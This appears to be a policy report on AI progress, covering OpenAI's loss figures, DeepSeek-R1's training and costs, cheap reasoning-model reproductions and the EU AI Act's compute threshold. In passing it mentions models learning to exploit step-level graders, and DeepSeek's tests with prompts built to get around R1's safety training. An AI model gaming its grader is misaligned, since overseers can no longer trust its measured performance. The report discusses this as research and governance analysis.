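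The two results are close because compute only tripled between the measurements. The distortion would be much larger if the company credited a method with its benefit after compute had grown a thousandfold. Davidson's example is mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the network for each piece of text. He imagines it saving just 10% at 10^20 operations but making training four times as efficient at 10^25.

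Davidson's reply does not refute the point about small actors. A company's yearly measurement may be nearly right for its own largest models but far too high for a group with a ten-thousandth of its compute. His proposed comparison would help regulators if companies ran it at several much smaller scales and published the results.

Steven Byrnes raises a broader objection in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He warns against treating the apparent agreement between three well-known figures as confirmation, because they describe different things. The figures are the 2024 analysis's halving time of eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei (a halving time of six months), and the threefold yearly rate in *The Price of Progress* (7½ months).

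The objection is sound. The 2024 figure concerns pretraining, and a single change of architecture accounts for much of it. Amodei's figure is an insider's guess, based on methods outsiders can't inspect. The third concerns inference, where distillation can lower costs without reducing the compute needed to train the original large model. Averaging the three would give a number that looks precise but doesn't measure any of these things.

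### OpenAI's pretraining losses

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published new evidence in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He released loss figures for 13 of the company's base models (models before post-training) since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own codebase that it had kept out of training. He also proposed loss as a measure on which developers could base shared safety standards.

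The measure is log-perplexity. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that it is calculated by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct token (a word or piece of a word), then averaging over all tokens. GPT-3.5 had a value of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026). A later model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. The fall from 0.91 to 0.76 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token rose from about 40% to 47%.

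METR fitted two straight lines to the data. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reported that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's log-perplexity to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and less than one year at the later rate.

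The estimated acceleration depends on the fit. Other reasonable fits give values from four to ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

The measurements also have problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens with GPT-4o and may not have corrected for the change. The test set is also small. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact, partly because newer models train on more code, which would give them an advantage on a test made of code.

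Evidence from open-weight models makes that last concern less serious. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (Ivanov) measured 19 models on code, web text and miscellaneous data, and found that the results correlated strongly.

Even if the acceleration is real, it may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes it to a backlog. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. Around March 2026 it solved the problem and applied the improvements together in a new base model, code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described as two years of research coming to fruition at the same time. The company then had spare compute to train larger models in quick succession.

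OpenAI's losses hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, then began to fall faster when Spud appeared. Techkoll, citing METR's update, reports that Anthropic's losses were already falling before 2026 and also seem to have fallen faster that year, though the change is less clear. This is roughly what one would expect if much of OpenAI's acceleration came from ending its own stall. But the end of that stall can't explain a faster decline at Anthropic, so research may have sped up as well.

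If there is a backlog, a forecast based on the flat period would underestimate the underlying pace of research, and one based on the steep period would overestimate it. Some of the steep decline would also come from larger training runs, which do not reduce the compute a follower needs.

### Why loss and capability diverge

Neither ECI nor METR's own capability index shows the acceleration one might expect if methods had suddenly begun to improve seven times faster. In a research note of 5 December, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich of METR propose an explanation based on how well models use many output tokens, for example to reason through a problem in steps. Progress in this skill can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss hardly changes. OpenAI may have relied more on it before 2026 and more on pretraining afterwards, which would have left the overall trend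 in capability fairly smooth. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a type of note that it reviews less thoroughly than its reports.

Two OpenAI models provide some support. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever works. Kaplan likewise reports that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved Anthropic's models but barely changed their loss.

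Ivanov estimated how quickly open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 improved without a reduction in base-model loss. Among models with equal loss, ECI scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so the gains at equal loss were about 52% of the total (interval 35% to 75%). The same may not hold for closed models, but a follower could clearly gain a lot of capability that doesn't show up in a loss curve.

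### From a loss slope to a compute factor

A sevenfold steeper fall in loss doesn't mean that the compute requirement falls seven times faster. A typical scaling law has the form

L = E + A · C^(−α)

where L is loss, C is training compute, and E is the lowest loss that any amount of training could reach. If the methods stay the same, lowering the loss from L₁ to L₂ requires compute to grow by a factor of

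((L₁ − E) / (L₂ − E))^(1/α)

The answer depends heavily on E, which differs from one test set to another. Outsiders don't know it for OpenAI's private code. In the scaling law used in *Meek Models*, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the removable loss, so α is about 0.155. Applying that value to the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 gives very different results:

| Assumed lowest loss E | Compute increase equivalent to the fall from 0.91 to 0.76 |
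|---|---|
| 0 | 3-fold |
| 0.3 | 6-fold |
| 0.6 | 71-fold |

Even with E and α known, the result would combine the effects of better methods and larger training runs. If the fall in loss were equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute and OpenAI had used three times as much compute, algorithms would account for only a factor of two. Raschka wishes OpenAI had plotted the losses against training compute instead of dates. Outsiders could then separate the two causes, but they would still need to know how much of the compute saving remains at the smaller scales where followers train.

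## DeepSeek-R1 and the cheap reproductions of reasoning models

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a language model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that matched o1 in mathematics and competitive programming, and described how it had trained the model. Around the same time, small teams announced reasoning models that they had trained for less than $500, each starting from a model on which someone else had already spent far more.

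### What OpenAI kept back

OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach o1 to reason at length. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1's accuracy rose steadily with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for strong American high school students, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems at the first attempt, the early release o1-preview solved 45%, and o1 itself solved 74%. Scores in programming and science also rose a lot, but on some natural language tasks human raters did not prefer o1-preview to GPT-4o.

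OpenAI did not release the weights or explain the training in enough detail for others to repeat it. It also hid the raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary written by the model, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Rivals can use reasoning text for distillation, and they have much less to copy if they see only final answers.

Other developers had to guess at the method. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang et al., 2025) lists attempts that used tree search or several models working together. DeepSeek tried two popular ideas and dropped both. One was to reward the model for each correct step, but steps are hard to define and check, and models learn to exploit the grader. The other was tree search, as used in the Go program AlphaGo, but it worked poorly because text has far more possible continuations than a board game.

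### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek started from V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model that uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The company had trained it to predict 14.8 trillion tokens of text, including a lot of mathematics and code.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek first turned this base model into R1-Zero by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked solutions to learn from. At each training step, the model attempted 32 questions 16 times each. A program checked its mathematics answers against the known ones and ran its code against test cases. The model earned rewards for passing these checks and for using the required format, but nobody graded the reasoning.

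The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), compares attempts at the same question with one another. If attempt i earns reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, a wrong one gets 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. The method therefore needs a base model that already succeeds some of the time.

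R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Its answers grew much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried other approaches, though DeepSeek had not taught it to do so.

R1-Zero was unpleasant to use, however. It mixed Chinese with English and often ignored instructions. DeepSeek produced the more polished R1 in four further stages:

1. It trained V3-Base on a few thousand readable examples, made by filtering and rewriting R1-Zero's solutions.
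2. It repeated the reinforcement learning, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. It had the resulting model generate about 600,000 reasoning examples, added about 200,000 on other tasks such as writing, and trained V3-Base on the whole set.
4. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that combined checkable questions with rewards for helpfulness and safety.

These stages barely changed the AIME score, but they raised the score on IF-Eval, which tests instruction following, from 46.6% to 83.3%. They also improved programming performance. The table compares DeepSeek's results for its own models with those for the December 2024 version of o1.

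| Test | V3 | R1-Zero | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2% | 77.9% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 90.2% | 95.9% | 97.3% | 96.4% |
| Codeforces (programming contests, rating) | 1,134 | 1,444 | 2,029 | 2,061 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 42.0% | 43.2% | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 12.2% | 53.3% | 61.7% |
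| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 59.1% | 75.8% | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 24.9% | 30.3% | 30.1% | 47.0% |

DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because o1 was difficult to access from mainland China. R1 is unlikely to owe its mathematics results to memorised test questions, because it solved 75% of the 2025 AIME, whose problems appeared after R1 was trained, compared with 80% for o1.

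R1 was far behind on SimpleQA, where even GPT-4o scored 38.2%. Longer reasoning does little to help a model recall facts it never learned, so this gap probably reflects differences between the companies' base models.

DeepSeek also used its 800,000 examples to train six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The one with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. When DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to the same Qwen base model, the resulting model scored only 47.0%, after more than 10,000 steps and about five million attempts at questions. Distillation took less compute and worked better because the smaller model could imitate good solutions that R1 had already generated.

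### What the published costs include

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800s, a variant of the H100 that Nvidia could sell to China until October 2023. That is about 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. DeepSeek calculated the cost by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. The lower half of the table uses the same price for R1.

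| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **Total** | **2,935,000** | **$5,870,000** |

DeepSeek first published R1's training cost in September 2025, when the paper appeared in *Nature*. The figure in the headline of CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* is only the marginal cost of turning a base model DeepSeek already had into R1. The base model itself cost about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

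Even $5.87 million is well below the full cost. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* reports that Bank of America called V3's figure "misleading" because it left out research, experiments and data. The total also excludes salaries, and more than 150 people contributed to R1. DeepSeek prepared for R1 by experimenting with a 30-billion-parameter model, after attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters failed.

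The assumed rental price also doesn't show how much hardware the company needed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei cited reports, which he could not confirm, that DeepSeek had 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth about $1 billion. If the reports are right, the chips cost roughly 180 times as much as V3's training run.

The cost of the final training run is a fair estimate of what a follower must spend on computing, because a follower who copies a published recipe need not repeat the failed experiments. The estimate is far too low for a company trying to reach a capability first, which must pay for those experiments as well.

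A threshold based on the number of training operations would miss most of the change from V3 to R1. The reasoning stages added only about 5% to V3's GPU-hours, yet R1 solved twice as many of the AIME problems as V3.

### Four cheaper projects

Two of the four best-known low-cost projects, *TinyZero* and *Sky-T1*, came from the University of California, Berkeley. In *TinyZero*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated R1-Zero's method on number puzzles. NovaSky made *Sky-T1* by training an existing model on another model's reasoning, and Muennighoff and colleagues did the same with far fewer examples. Hugging Face's *Open R1* (2025) set out to rebuild the training code and data that DeepSeek had not published for R1.

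| Project | Starting model | Training material | Hardware | Training cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyZero | Qwen2.5 base, 3 billion parameters | Number puzzles and multiplication | 2 GPUs | Under $30 | Checks its work and searches for solutions on these tasks |
| Sky-T1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 17,000 examples from Alibaba's QwQ | 8 H100s, 19 hours | $450 | 43.3% on AIME 2024 |
| s1 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 1,000 examples from Google's Gemini | 16 H100s, 26 minutes | About $20 | 56.7% on AIME 2024 |
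| Open R1 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 350,000 examples from R1 | Not stated | Not stated | Matches DeepSeek's own 7-billion-parameter distilled model |

The s1 cost is an estimate that applies Sky-T1's price of about $3 per GPU-hour to seven GPU-hours.

TinyZero's main task was Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The 3-billion-parameter model learned to check its attempts and search for better ones, while a version with half a billion parameters failed to learn to reason. The team described its work as a reproduction of R1-Zero "in countdown and multiplication tasks". The Independent explained the puzzle's role in *DeepSeek AI replicated for just $30 using Countdown game*, but also wrote that the researchers claimed to have reproduced DeepSeek's chatbot, which would be a far larger achievement.

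Sky-T1 was online by 9 January 2025, before R1 came out. Its teacher, QwQ, was an open-weight model whose developer had not explained its training method. The Berkeley team collected QwQ's solutions, discarded those with wrong answers and had GPT-4o-mini tidy up the rest. In the team's comparison, the trained model beat o1-preview on the AIME by 43.3% to 40.0% but lost on GPQA Diamond by 56.8% to 75.2%. Training models of 7 and 14 billion parameters brought only modest gains.

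For s1, Muennighoff and colleagues gathered 59,029 questions and had Gemini write out its reasoning for each. They removed questions that either of two Qwen models could solve, then chose 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring those that had needed long reasoning. When the trained model was about to stop reasoning, their software added the word "Wait" to make it continue, which raised its AIME score from 50.0% to 56.7%.

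The $20 doesn't include the cost of generating the 59,029 solutions and selecting 1,000 of them. Training on 1,000 examples chosen at random gave much worse results, while training on all 59,029 gave little improvement over the selected 1,000.

Small differences between these AIME scores mean little, because the exam set has only 30 problems. The extra thinking let s1 solve two more problems, but scores for the same untrained Qwen model differed by three problems, with NovaSky reporting 16.7% and Muennighoff and colleagues 26.7%.

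Most of the known expense of Open R1 went to generating examples. For an early dataset, Hugging Face used 512 H100s to generate 180,000 solutions a day. The dataset kept 220,000 problems with at least one correct solution. At $3 per GPU-hour, the cluster would cost about $37,000 a day to rent, so generating the dataset would have cost at least $45,000. Anyone can now download it instead of paying to generate their own.

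The final version of the 7-billion-parameter model came out in May 2025. According to a copy of the project's log on Ecosyste.ms, this completed the first step of the project. The later steps were to reproduce R1-Zero's reinforcement learning and then the full sequence of training stages. Also according to the log, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's solutions to programming problems beat R1 on problems from an international olympiad, so a distilled model can outperform its teacher on a narrow task.

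### Copying a method, drawing out an ability and building one

TinyZero showed that a small team could make R1-Zero's method work on number puzzles, a toy task. That is useful to anyone planning a larger run, but it is very weak evidence that the same $30 would buy skill at anything else.

Sky-T1 and s1 achieved more. Their models solved hard problems of several kinds, probably because training drew out an ability that Qwen's base model already had. s1's thousand training examples are too few to teach much mathematics, and by the team's own automatic grading, only 53.6% of them reached the correct answer. The model seems to have learned to reason at length and check its work more than it learned any particular solution.

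DeepSeek similarly concluded from its own results that pretrained models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning. Its base model, V3, may have gained some of that potential from other companies' models, because the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not add such text deliberately.

To test whether reinforcement learning works without such exposure, DeepSeek applied it to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released in August 2024, before o1. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-trained version. Reinforcement learning can therefore work without copied reasoning text, though the score was far below R1's. The 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had tried early in R1's development made no meaningful progress on the exam. Qwen2-Math's specialised training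 may explain why it did better.

All four projects built the ability on already pretrained models. Starting from scratch would have meant pretraining a base model first, which for V3 cost about $5.3 million, even excluding the earlier experiments.

The base model also limits what cheap training can add. Sky-T1 and s1 roughly matched or beat o1-preview in mathematics but scored more than ten percentage points lower on GPQA Diamond, which tests biology, chemistry and physics. For a danger that depends on detailed scientific knowledge, such as help with a biological weapon, a high score in competition mathematics would overstate how close a cheap reproduction had come to o1-preview.

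### Whether R1 broke the cost trend

The news that a Chinese company had matched OpenAI for under $6 million alarmed investors, and Nvidia's shares fell about 17%. Many people concluded that powerful AI had suddenly become far cheaper to build.

A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 supports that reading. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that the 405-billion-parameter version took 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on better chips and performed no better than V3. V3 came out only five months later and needed one-eleventh of the GPU-hours. At that pace, the GPU-hours needed for a given level of performance would fall more than 300-fold a year. But a critic of the catch-up analysis in the previous section singled out this same Llama model as wasteful, so much of the gap probably reflects Llama's inefficiency.

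Amodei instead compared V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which his company, Anthropic, had trained for "a few $10M's" 9 to 12 months before he wrote. He assumes that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls fourfold each year, so a model as good as Sonnet should by then have cost three to four times less. He judged V3 to be worse than Sonnet by the equivalent of about a twofold difference in training cost. A training cost for V3 about eight times lower than Sonnet's would therefore have been in line with that trend.

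Eight times V3's reported cost is $45 million, so V3 beat this trend only if Sonnet cost more than that. Amodei did not give Sonnet's exact cost, but he said V3 was on the trend at best. He runs a competitor and was defending export controls on chips, so he was hardly neutral, and the twofold difference in quality is also his guess. But the faster rates that seem most likely for benchmark performance, 6- to 20-fold a year, would make V3 even less exceptional.

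V3's size and training data lead to the same conclusion. A common rule puts training compute at six operations per active parameter per token:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using a somewhat different method, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicts that training V3 would take 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million GPU-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. V3 was an efficient model, but its training took about as much compute as existing scaling laws predict for its design. The agreement makes the reported cost more believable, although, as Amodei points out, outsiders can check the model's size but not how many tokens DeepSeek used.

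The additional $294,000 spent on R1 is harder to compare with a trend, because Amodei's estimate mainly concerns pretrained models like V3. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and he argued that spending $1 million on it instead of $100,000 was enough at the time for huge gains. He called this a temporary "crossover point", when several companies could make good reasoning models if they started from a strong base model. He expected companies to raise their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, after which few would be able to keep up.

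Amodei also considered R1 much less interesting than V3. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong post on his essay, objects that R1-Zero stood out most, and quotes the team behind the ARC-AGI benchmark, who called it "significantly more important than R1". The post leaves open whether the leading companies already knew that such simple training would work. If they did, R1-Zero taught them little, but it was still news to everyone else.

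Amodei is probably right about V3's cost. The reasoning step brought an unusually large gain for its price, but OpenAI had already achieved that gain with o1. OpenAI has not published o1's training cost, so outsiders can't tell whether DeepSeek spent less.

### Which barriers fell

OpenAI's secrecy about its method protected o1 for about four months. DeepSeek then worked out a method that gave similar results and published it, so later developers could avoid the dead ends DeepSeek had hit. Hiding o1's reasoning text did not prevent distillation for long either, because QwQ, Gemini and R1 all produced reasoning text that others could train on. As with GPT-2, the restriction could last only until another capable developer chose to publish its own work.

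The last step, adding o1-like reasoning to a strong base model, also became cheap. A team could do it for about $300,000 with DeepSeek's full method, or for a few hundred dollars with distillation, which gives a lower score. Those prices are for matching the level o1 had reached in 2024. If Amodei's forecast is right, the same step costs far more for a company trying to lead.

The cost of a strong base model fell much less. Someone with $1,000 could not have trained V3 or Qwen2.5-32B, and estimates of the cost of catching up that start from Sky-T1's $450 leave out almost all the spending it depended on. But once a developer publishes a base model, others can build on it without paying to train it.

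DeepSeek released R1's weights, so anyone who only wanted to use its abilities could skip training. The company's example setup for running the full model uses 16 H800s, which cost $32 an hour at the price it assumes. The distilled models need much less hardware.

People who download R1's weights can also run the model without its external safety filter. When DeepSeek tested R1 with prompts designed to get around its safety training, 85.9% of the answers were unsafe without the filter and 4.3% were unsafe with it.

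## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union presumes that an AI model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Training DeepSeek's R1 took about a third of that number, and the model matched o1 in mathematics.

The threshold is part of the AI Act, which the EU published in July 2024. It applies to general-purpose AI models, such as large language models, which can perform many tasks.

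### What the Act requires above the threshold

Under Article 51, a model poses a systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model as posing a systemic risk if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, whatever its training compute, according to the text published by Prighter. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists.

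The provider of such a model must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and ensure cybersecurity. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The law firm Pinsent Masons explains that the Act expects providers to know before training ends that a model will cross the threshold, because they have to reserve the compute in advance.

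A provider can rebut the presumption by arguing that its model "exceptionally does not present systemic risks". This is hard before training, when there is no model to test. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, suggests that the provider could compare its planned model with existing ones.

Under Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory text, the count includes pretraining and other work meant to improve the model before release, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. In 2025 the Commission also consulted on a rule for companies that modify someone else's model. According to Pinsent Masons, a company would become responsible if its changes used more than a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Judging by GPU-hours, turning DeepSeek's V3 into R1 took about a twentieth of that.

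Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The wording on ai-act-law.eu lists algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons, but does not specify whether the threshold should go up or down. The Commission can make the change through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, without putting the law through the full legislative process again.

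### Enforcement and the stalled revision

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

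The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). By October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of its work. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter whose signatories warn that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to check those declarations, including the compute figures.

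Governments and experts have pressed for a new threshold since at least mid-2025. France and Germany wanted a higher one to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi's *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (2025). An internal Commission note from February 2026 listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But in April the Commission still had not committed to a change, according to Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026). The threshold was still 10^25 in September, when Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026) surveyed the thresholds in force.

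Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 operations and reviewing it twice a year. They want it to cover only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and they think 10^25 covers too many, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. The Joint Research Centre published the study as outside advice, which does not represent the Commission's position.

### Why the threshold catches more models each year

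Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed fixed thresholds. They first estimate the yearly growth of all compute used for AI, getting a factor of 6.3 from past training runs and 3.4 from an analysis of chip supply and data-centre construction. They give the lower figure three times as much weight, for a weighted average of about 4.1.

They then assume that developers spend 40% of this compute on training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to running models and to experiments. To divide the training compute among models of different sizes, they use a pattern that held from 2017 to 2023:

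F(m) = (m / m_max)^k

Here F(m) is the share of a year's training compute spent on models that each used m operations or fewer, m_max is the size of the largest training run that year, and k is between 0.9 and 1.1. If k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest account for 90% of the compute. The largest run in 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 operations, out of 1.35 × 10^26 for all the models in the data.

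A simplified version of this model shows why the count rises. Suppose k is 1 and the largest run takes a share s of the year's training compute. The number of new models above a threshold τ is then approximately

N = (1/s) · ln(m_max / τ)

If s is 15% and the largest run is ten times the threshold, about 15 new models exceed the threshold that year. If the largest run then grows fourfold and the threshold doesn't change, the number of new models above it rises by about nine the next year. If the threshold also rises fourfold, the number stays at about 15.

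Kumar and Manning's full simulation, which varies the uncertain inputs, shows the same contrast:

| Threshold | Models above it in April 2025 | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | About 30 | 165 by the end of 2028 | 103–306 |
| 10^26 operations | 2 | 81 by the end of 2028 | 45–148 |
| A tenth of the largest run so far | – | 14–16 new models a year | 6–35 a year |

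In the median projection, each member of a 36-person unit would have four or five models to cover by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would temporarily halve the total. If the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold a year, they will be ten times larger in about a year and a half, and as many new models would then exceed 10^26 each year as exceed 10^25 now.

The number of models the EU has to supervise could be quite different from the forecast. Kumar and Manning's data include only notable models, so the forecast probably misses some, and it leaves out companies that modify existing models. But it includes models that developers may release only in China, and image and video generators that may not count as general-purpose. It also relies on outside estimates of training compute, which have typically been too high for Anthropic's models. The number still seems likely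 to rise as long as developers keep spending more on training.

### Why equally capable models fall below it

Efficiency gains have the opposite effect. At catch-up rates of 6- to 20-fold a year, developers will be able to match a model that takes 10^26 operations today with one that takes fewer than 10^25 within 9 to 15 months. The newer model may be just as useful to an attacker, but its provider will not face the presumption. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would remove that delay.

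The Commission therefore has to decide what the threshold is for. To keep covering the capabilities that required 10^25 operations in 2023, it would have had to lower the threshold to about 4.6 × 10^23 by 2026, even if the compute required fell at the slow rate of 2.8-fold a year. To keep pace with the largest training runs, if those grew fourfold a year, it would have had to raise the threshold to 6.4 × 10^26 over the same period. The second threshold is about 1,400 times the first.

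The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities supports a higher threshold, because it compares each model with the most advanced ones. A model that was exceptional in 2023 no longer meets that definition, even if it is still dangerous. Erben and colleagues also favour keeping the threshold in line with the leading models. They would lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models unless the EU added another condition, such as a development date. They would rely on other powers to address dangerous capabilities that spread to models trained with less compute.

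Their advice assumes that training compute is growing faster than algorithms are improving, and they name the reverse as one of two ways the approach could fail. This may already have happened, since algorithmic progress of 6- to 20-fold exceeds the four- to fivefold growth in compute that they cite. The comparison is rough because the figures for algorithmic progress are catch-up rates, while the threshold is meant to find new models.

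### The case for compute as a first filter

The strengths of training compute as a regulatory threshold are mostly practical. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, point out that a developer can calculate it easily and estimate it before training begins. A cloud company can help check the figure without seeing the model's design. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable, so a developer that cuts compute to escape regulation will usually get a weaker model.

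Training costs also rise with compute, so a compute threshold spares small developers. Pretraining with 10^25 operations would cost about $16 million at the efficiency and GPU rental price DeepSeek reported for V3. Most universities and small companies can't afford that, though the price keeps falling.

Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for risk. They would use it only to decide which models to examine further, and would then choose safeguards based on tests of those models. The AI Act mostly works this way, since crossing the threshold leads to notification and evaluation, not a ban.

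They acknowledge that capability tests and risk estimates are better guides to danger. But most such tests require a finished model, and the number of users is unknown until after release. Of the measures they consider, training compute is the most practical for deciding whom to watch before a training run.

They advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because fine-tuning usually added about 1% and never more than about 14% in the large models they knew of. A few months later, o1 showed how much a modest amount of further training could add to a model's capabilities, so the EU's broader count was the better choice.

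### Hooker's case against

*On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed threshold to work. When it was published, nobody had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 operations, and researchers had a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Some known harms, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised data, occur in models trained with far less compute than either threshold.

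Her evidence includes small models that beat much larger ones. Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM. On a public leaderboard of open models, more and more large models scored below the best model with under 13 billion parameters.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than they look because they are based on parameter counts instead of operations, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than its size suggests. Many of the large models were also older or poorly trained, so the comparisons are little help in judging whether the most capable models of a given year are among those that used the most compute. But they show that a model far below a threshold can match an older one above it, which is a serious problem if the aim is to control a fixed capability.

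Hooker also objects that policies do not specify how to count operations, which invites manipulation. Erben and colleagues address this by having providers estimate compute in two ways, from the hardware used and from the model's size and training data. For 23 models with both estimates, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. This difference matters little for a threshold that regulators would move by factors of ten.

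Deciding which operations to count is harder. Erben and colleagues would count all those that directly update the final model or generate material specifically for it. But they would exempt operations from detailed tracking if together they made up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for the details. The reasoning training that produced R1 would fall within that exemption, although it doubled V3's score on the AIME.

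Hooker proposes replacing the fixed number with a threshold that adjusts automatically to cover a certain percentile of each year's models. She would also combine several measures in a risk index, so that compute is not the only test. Kumar and Manning's forecast suggests that a moving threshold would keep the number of covered models manageable. But a developer could not be sure in advance whether its model would be covered, because that would depend on what rivals trained. Leading companies could also influence the threshold by choosing when to disclose their largest training runs.

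### Reasoning training and computation during use

When the EU drafted the Act, pretraining used 90% to 99% of training compute. Epoch AI argues that newer methods have weakened the link between total compute and capability. It wrote the post making this argument with policy staff from Google DeepMind, whose parent company has models subject to these rules.

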